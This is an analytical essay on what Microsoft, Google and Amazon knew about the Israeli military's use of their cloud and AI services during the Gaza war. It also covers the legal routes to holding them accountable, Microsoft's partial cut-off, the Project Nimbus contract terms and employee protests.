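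Most of this evidence is about the archive. The army's operational cloud overloaded, but the army says it kept its attack systems there. Another source said that an intelligence system behind many of the attacks had crashed under 30 times the usual number of users, and that the army had considered moving it to public servers, but this does not show that it did so. The companies could have helped the targeting systems indirectly by taking other work off the military's machines, though nobody has published figures showing how much this mattered.

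Most of the evidence against dependence comes from 2025. The Israeli official said that losing some of Microsoft's services did no operational damage, and the military had reportedly backed up the data beforehand. Intelligence sources said the military planned to move the intercepted calls to AWS, according to an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

None of this shows that the military could have done without commercial clouds altogether. If it moved the calls from Microsoft to Amazon, it replaced one American supplier with another. The test also came nearly two years after the overload, which gave the military plenty of time to buy servers and make copies. An official has reason to play down the loss of a supplier, just as Dembinsky, speaking at an industry conference, had reason to praise hers.

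The evidence therefore supports the claim fairly well for the mass archive, but much less well for the choice of targets. Without rented storage, the military would probably have kept fewer recordings for less time and searched them more slowly. There is no good evidence that it would have had to stop producing targets, and the people who used the AWS system described it as a supplement. This fits Loewenstein's statement to Hedges less well than his more cautious one, that it is "hard to say" whether Israel could have managed.

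### What each company knew

All three companies knew they were selling to the Israeli defence establishment. Dadon says he held many meetings with their representatives in Israel and the United States. He was also in contact with them about Project Sirius, a proposed cloud for the military and defence ministry alone, cut off from the internet and intended for classified systems. Israel had not signed a Sirius contract with any of them by August 2024, but the companies had learned from the talks what kind of work Israel had in mind.

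Dadon also said that supplying the Israeli military was "the strongest marketing" and "a laboratory" for the companies. That supports Loewenstein's view of their motive, although it comes from the buyer rather than the companies.

Microsoft knew by the end of 2021 that Unit 8200 was interested in its cloud, because its chief executive had met the unit's commander. Internal company data also tied several Azure subscriptions to the unit, according to an AP story that Value the Markets carried as *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*. In the weeks after 7 October 2023, Microsoft gave Israel emergency help in finding hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. It must therefore have known something about what those requests were for, so it did not lack visibility in every case. The meeting and the subscriptions don't establish whether managers knew before August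 2025 that the unit was storing intercepted calls.

In 2022 Itai Binyamin, an AI expert then working with Azure, told graduates of Dembinsky's unit that they could run Microsoft's AI on their own disconnected servers. He demonstrated its face recognition on a news video, where it identified the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh. Microsoft's later statement that it cannot see what customers do on their own servers was true, but the company itself offered the option of running its AI there.

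Google knew from the first weeks of the war that the defence ministry wanted more AI, and by March 2024 that it wanted to bring in more units. The ministry was still asking for more in November 2024. These requests make it hard to believe that Google's managers thought of Nimbus as purely civilian. Google would not have learned from the requests whom the military was watching or bombing, and no published document shows that anyone at the company knew.

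The evidence of what Amazon knew is the most specific and the most recent to come out. If The Guardian's account is accurate, Rolling Stone told the company in early 2024 what the photographs were for. AWS's reply about visibility doesn't address this, because a supplier can know what a customer has told it without looking inside the customer's files. However, the notice may have reached only an account manager. The Guardian also asked Amazon whether it knew of the plan to move the intercepted calls to its servers, but Amazon did not answer that question.

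## Who could hold the companies responsible

Loewenstein says that Silicon Valley "must be held accountable" but doesn't say by whom. Courts could award damages or convict executives, and regulators could impose fines. Employees and governments could also press the companies to stop the work. Of the three companies, only Microsoft has stopped any of it so far, and it did so without a court order.

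### What a court would have to find

Someone who helps another person commit a crime can share responsibility for it by aiding and abetting. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required prosecutors to prove that the help had a substantial effect on the crime and that the helper knew they were assisting it. The International Criminal Court's statute is stricter about the helper's state of mind, requiring that the help be given "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. That court tries only individuals, so a case there would be against executives.

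In 2005 a Dutch court in The Hague applied the knowledge test to the sale of an ordinary commercial product. Frans van Anraat had sold Iraq thiodiglycol, a chemical used in the textile industry, and Saddam Hussein's government made mustard gas from it. The court convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes because he knew what the chemical was for. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of the genocidal intent.

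Cloud storage has even more uses than thiodiglycol, a chemical used to make mustard gas, so a prosecutor would have to connect a particular service to particular crimes. The best candidate is the archive of intercepted calls on Azure, which officers reportedly used to prepare air strikes. The court would then have to decide whether those strikes were unlawful and whether the archive contributed substantially to them, though it need not have been indispensable.

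Knowledge is harder to prove. *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (The Intercept, 2025) reports that Google had doubts about controlling Israel's use of Nimbus before it signed the contract. Those doubts show that Google was aware of a risk, but a court would also want to know what managers learned once the war had begun. Amazon would be in a more awkward position if the military did tell it what the uploaded photographs were for. Even then, someone would have to show that matching the faces led to crimes.

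Where a court requires purpose, an ordinary sale is rarely enough to prove it, because most suppliers want to be paid and don't care how buyers use what they sell. Loewenstein's claim about motive could matter in such a court, since proof that a company wanted Gaza as a showcase for targeting would be strong evidence of purpose.

### Cisco v. Doe

The United States is the obvious place to sue, since all three companies have their headquarters there. From 1980 onwards, foreign victims of human rights abuses sued there under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims about violations of international law. In June 2026 the Supreme Court closed that route.

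The facts of *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) were close to those of the cloud dispute. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement, said that the American company Cisco had developed surveillance technology that allowed China to identify and arrest them. A federal appeals court had let much of their case proceed. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the US Supreme Court's majority that only Congress, not judges, may create new rights to sue over violations of international norms, so nobody can sue under the Alien Tort Statute for aiding such violations. The Court also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act, which allows claims against anyone who "subjects" a person to torture, does not cover those who only help.

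The votes were 6–3 on the older statute and 8–1 on the torture law, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented on both. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* quotes her accusing the majority of "unabashedly remaking the law in its preferred image".

The ruling would stop a Palestinian plaintiff's claim under the Alien Tort Statute before any judge looked at the evidence, even if that evidence included a memo proving that Amazon knew exactly what Israel was doing. But the Court did not decide that such help is lawful, and plaintiffs can still try ordinary injury claims. Villagers from Aceh in Indonesia brought such claims against ExxonMobil over abuses by soldiers guarding its gas operations, and the company settled in 2023, more than twenty years after they sued.

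In Abolitionist Law Center's *Microsoft Corporation Provided with Notice of Exposure to Liability* (2025), legal groups told Microsoft that it risked civil and criminal liability for aiding atrocity crimes. Google's Sundar Pichai and Thomas Kurian, who runs its cloud business, received a similar letter dated 19 May 2026, Abolitionist Law Center's *Notice of Exposure to Liability for Involvement in Grave Human Rights Violations* (2026). Neither letter is a lawsuit, but executives who received one will find it harder to claim later that they were not warned. It is unclear what Loewenstein means by "legally liable", but no court is known to have found Google, Amazon or Microsoft liable for helping Israel commit crimes in Gaza.

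### A UN report and a data protection complaint

Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories, accused more than 60 companies of advancing the destruction of Gaza, the building of settlements and the displacement of Palestinians in a report of 30 June 2025, according to Truthout's *Microsoft Faces Reckoning for Assisting Israel’s Genocide in Gaza*. She wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were among those companies, gave Israel almost government-wide access to their cloud and AI technology. Albanese is an independent expert appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, and her findings are not binding.

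Israel's mission in Geneva called the report legally groundless and defamatory. The Washington Post reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin called the UN antisemitic and told employees that using the word "genocide" for Gaza offended many Jewish people. In July the US government imposed sanctions on Albanese, partly because she had urged the International Criminal Court to act against American companies and executives. None of these responses addressed the data the Israeli military kept on the companies' servers.

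A data protection complaint against Microsoft is narrower and may get further. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties sent internal Microsoft files to Ireland's Data Protection Commission and alleged that the company's Irish business had facilitated the mass processing of illegal surveillance data, according to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025). The commission has jurisdiction because Microsoft's European headquarters are in Ireland, and it said the complaint was "currently under assessment", AFP's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025) reported.

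The regulator would ask whether the processing of personal data was lawful and which duties fell on Microsoft, without having to decide whether anyone committed a war crime. The most serious breaches carry fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Microsoft's likely defence is in its reply to the campaign group Eko, which accused it of rapidly moving the data elsewhere after The Guardian's investigation. In The Times of Israel's *Microsoft slapped with EU complaint over alleged storage of Israeli surveillance data*, a Microsoft spokesperson says that customers own their data and that the customer chose to transfer it in August. European law puts most of the duties on whoever decides what to do with the data, but a company that only stores it has some too.

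A similar complaint would be hard to bring against Google and Amazon. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that they agreed to build data centres in Israel so that government data would not be exposed to foreign regulation.

### What Microsoft cut off and what it kept

On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit in the Israeli defence ministry. The review had found evidence supporting "elements of" The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and did not open any of the ministry's files.

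That method weakens the argument that a cloud provider cannot act because it cannot see its customers' work. Microsoft found enough in its business records to conclude that it should stop, and Google and Amazon presumably keep similar records. But The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) points out that the method could not establish exactly what the military had stored or how officers had used it.

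The cut-off was narrow and, Smith said, did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel. Microsoft says in its final account of the affair, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, that it still provides the defence ministry with software, professional services, Azure, and AI services including translation. The ministry's contract comes up for renewal at the end of 2026, and Globes reported in May that both sides wanted to continue on a smaller scale. By then defence computing units had reportedly moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google.

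A further investigation led to changes at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. Investigators from headquarters looked at whether local managers had been open about the ministry's use of Microsoft systems. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, and several managers responsible for governance left in May 2026, and Microsoft put the office under its French business. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from a business and human rights institute, suggests that the first review had cleared the company partly because "those who knew most told the least". Microsoft's summary does not mention the departures, but it promises closer checks before national security contracts and an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns.

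Better checks would need to detect misuse that Microsoft's earlier ones missed. In a shareholder proposal, IPJC (2026), a Catholic justice organisation in Seattle, notes that The Guardian identified the misuse and Microsoft's own human rights due diligence did not. In *Microsoft Took a Step Toward Human Rights Accountability* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, welcomes Microsoft's changes but complains that the company has not explained exactly which services it suspended.

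### What Google and Amazon signed

Google and Amazon have reportedly agreed not to do what Microsoft did. Davies and Abraham (2025) report in *Israel demanded Google and Amazon use secret ‘wink’ to sidestep legal orders* that, according to leaked Israeli documents, the companies cannot suspend Israel's access to Nimbus even if it breaks their terms of service. Israel may use "any service that is permitted by Israeli law", provided it does not infringe copyright or resell the technology. If the companies cut it off anyway, they face financial penalties and a lawsuit for breach of contract. Israeli officials wanted these terms because they expected employees, shareholders or European courts to pressure the companies.

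The documents also describe a secret signal, the "winking mechanism". If a foreign court or investigator obtains Israeli data and forbids the company to say so, the company must send Israel a payment within 24 hours, with the amount based on that country's dialling code. Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts* gives the examples of 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39). If even that would break the gag order, the company pays 100,000 shekels without identifying the country. Microsoft reportedly lost the Nimbus bid partly because it refused some of Israel's terms.

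Both companies deny evading legal orders. Google called the idea "categorically wrong", and Amazon said it had no process for getting around its confidentiality obligations. Neither answered when Davies and Abraham asked whether it had ever sent the signal. Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted, but repeated that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract.

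Even if Google is right about that, it may be unable to enforce the policy. A cloud provider's usual remedy is to switch off the customer's account. If Google has given up the right to do that, it can complain to the finance ministry, which can ignore the complaint, or turn down work that the contract does not require. It could also break the contract and pay the penalty.

Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, warns that security agencies may avoid private suppliers if companies start cutting them off. In 2021, Israel had already protected itself against being cut off through the Nimbus terms.

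In April 2026, EFF said that Amazon had ignored its letters and that Google had repeatedly promised answers without taking any meaningful action. It wants both companies to publish an independent assessment of Nimbus, explain how they enforce their AI principles, and commit to suspending services where there is a credible risk of serious harm. The first two demands would not interrupt the service, but the contract reportedly forbids suspending it, so the companies could sincerely make the third commitment only if they were willing to breach the contract.

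EFF concedes that there is not conclusive public evidence of misuse for every company, but calls waiting for it "willful blindness". In American criminal law, that phrase describes someone who believes a fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it, and courts can treat this as knowledge. The companies would answer that they don't read their customers' files. That is a reasonable defense for not knowing what the files contain, but a weaker one for agreeing to the contract, because Google reportedly accepted terms that limited its power to intervene even though its own staff had warned it of the risks.

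### Employees

Employees objected to Nimbus long before the war. In October 2021 The Guardian published an open letter in which anonymous Google and Amazon workers asked their employers to withdraw from the contract. More than 90 people at Google and more than 300 at Amazon had signed it, but both companies kept the contract.

Google fired 28 people after the sit-ins of April 2024 and more later, about 50 in total according to No Tech for Apartheid. The company said protesters had disrupted its offices and physically impeded colleagues. Fired workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects collective action by employees, arguing that Google had retaliated against them for lawful protest.

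At Microsoft, a group called No Azure for Apartheid interrupted the company's developer conference in May 2025. In August, protesters camped at its headquarters and entered Smith's office. Microsoft fired employees who had taken part, citing serious breaches of its policies. A year later, organisers were still calling on Microsoft to end its ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

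In the latest campaign, a group called Amazon Worker Intifada started one petition inside Amazon and another for the public after The Guardian reported on Rekognition in November 2026. The group wants Amazon to investigate and to stop selling facial recognition to Israel, according to Saunders (2026), *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition*.

Accounts differ on how much the protests influenced Microsoft. IHRB credits the decision to outside journalism and the legal review that followed, and says internal criticism did not trigger it. EFF credits employees, along with the press and civil society.

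The timing suggests that press coverage influenced Microsoft more than employee protests did. Microsoft had already heard its employees' concerns when it announced in May 2025 that it had found no evidence of harm. It opened the second review on 15 August, nine days after The Guardian's article and before the encampment. Smith thanked the newspaper for information that the company could not have obtained itself. But The Guardian had relied partly on leaked documents and sources at Microsoft, so some people inside the company probably had more influence by talking to reporters than others could have by interrupting speeches. The protests may also have made it harder for Microsoft to settle for another reassuring review.

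European data law is a less convincing explanation for the first cut-off. Smith justified it by citing the company's rules against mass surveillance, and the Irish complaint came more than two months later, though Microsoft's lawyers could have seen the risk earlier because the servers were in Europe. The law better explains the events of 2026, when concern about legal exposure in Europe was reportedly part of the reason for investigating the Israeli office.

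Google's staff have protested for longer without getting a similar result. Google is also bound by the Nimbus contract, and no investigation has yet shown its managers a specific breach as clearly as The Guardian showed one to Microsoft's. Amazon is bound by the same contract, but it may now be a better test of staff pressure because its workers have a detailed report about a named product.

### Spain's arms contracts

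Loewenstein cites Spain's cancelled arms contracts as proof that pressure works. In April 2025 the Spanish government cancelled an order for police ammunition from an Israeli company after its left-wing coalition partners objected. Later that year it cancelled larger contracts for Israeli-designed anti-tank missiles and rocket launchers. Political pressure clearly affected at least what Spain bought.

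Spain, however, could act by refusing to buy because it was the customer. In the cloud dispute Israel is the customer and the sellers are American, so Spain has no contract with Israel to cancel. It could stop buying from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but that would be much more disruptive than choosing another missile, since ministries would have to move their records and software, and few providers could take on all that work.

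European governments acting together might still have some influence. Nimbus brings in so little money that losing even a modest number of public contracts elsewhere could cost Amazon more than Israel pays it. The companies would have to weigh that threat against the penalties for breaking the Nimbus contract and the likely reaction in Washington. The US government has the most direct power over American exporters, but its sanctions on Albanese suggest it would rather protect these companies than restrain them.

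European governments can cancel orders, as Spain did with missiles, and they also have power over data on their own territory. Irish and Dutch regulators could have examined Unit 8200's archive while it was on servers in their countries. By the time Irish regulators received a complaint in December 2025, the Israeli military had moved its data.
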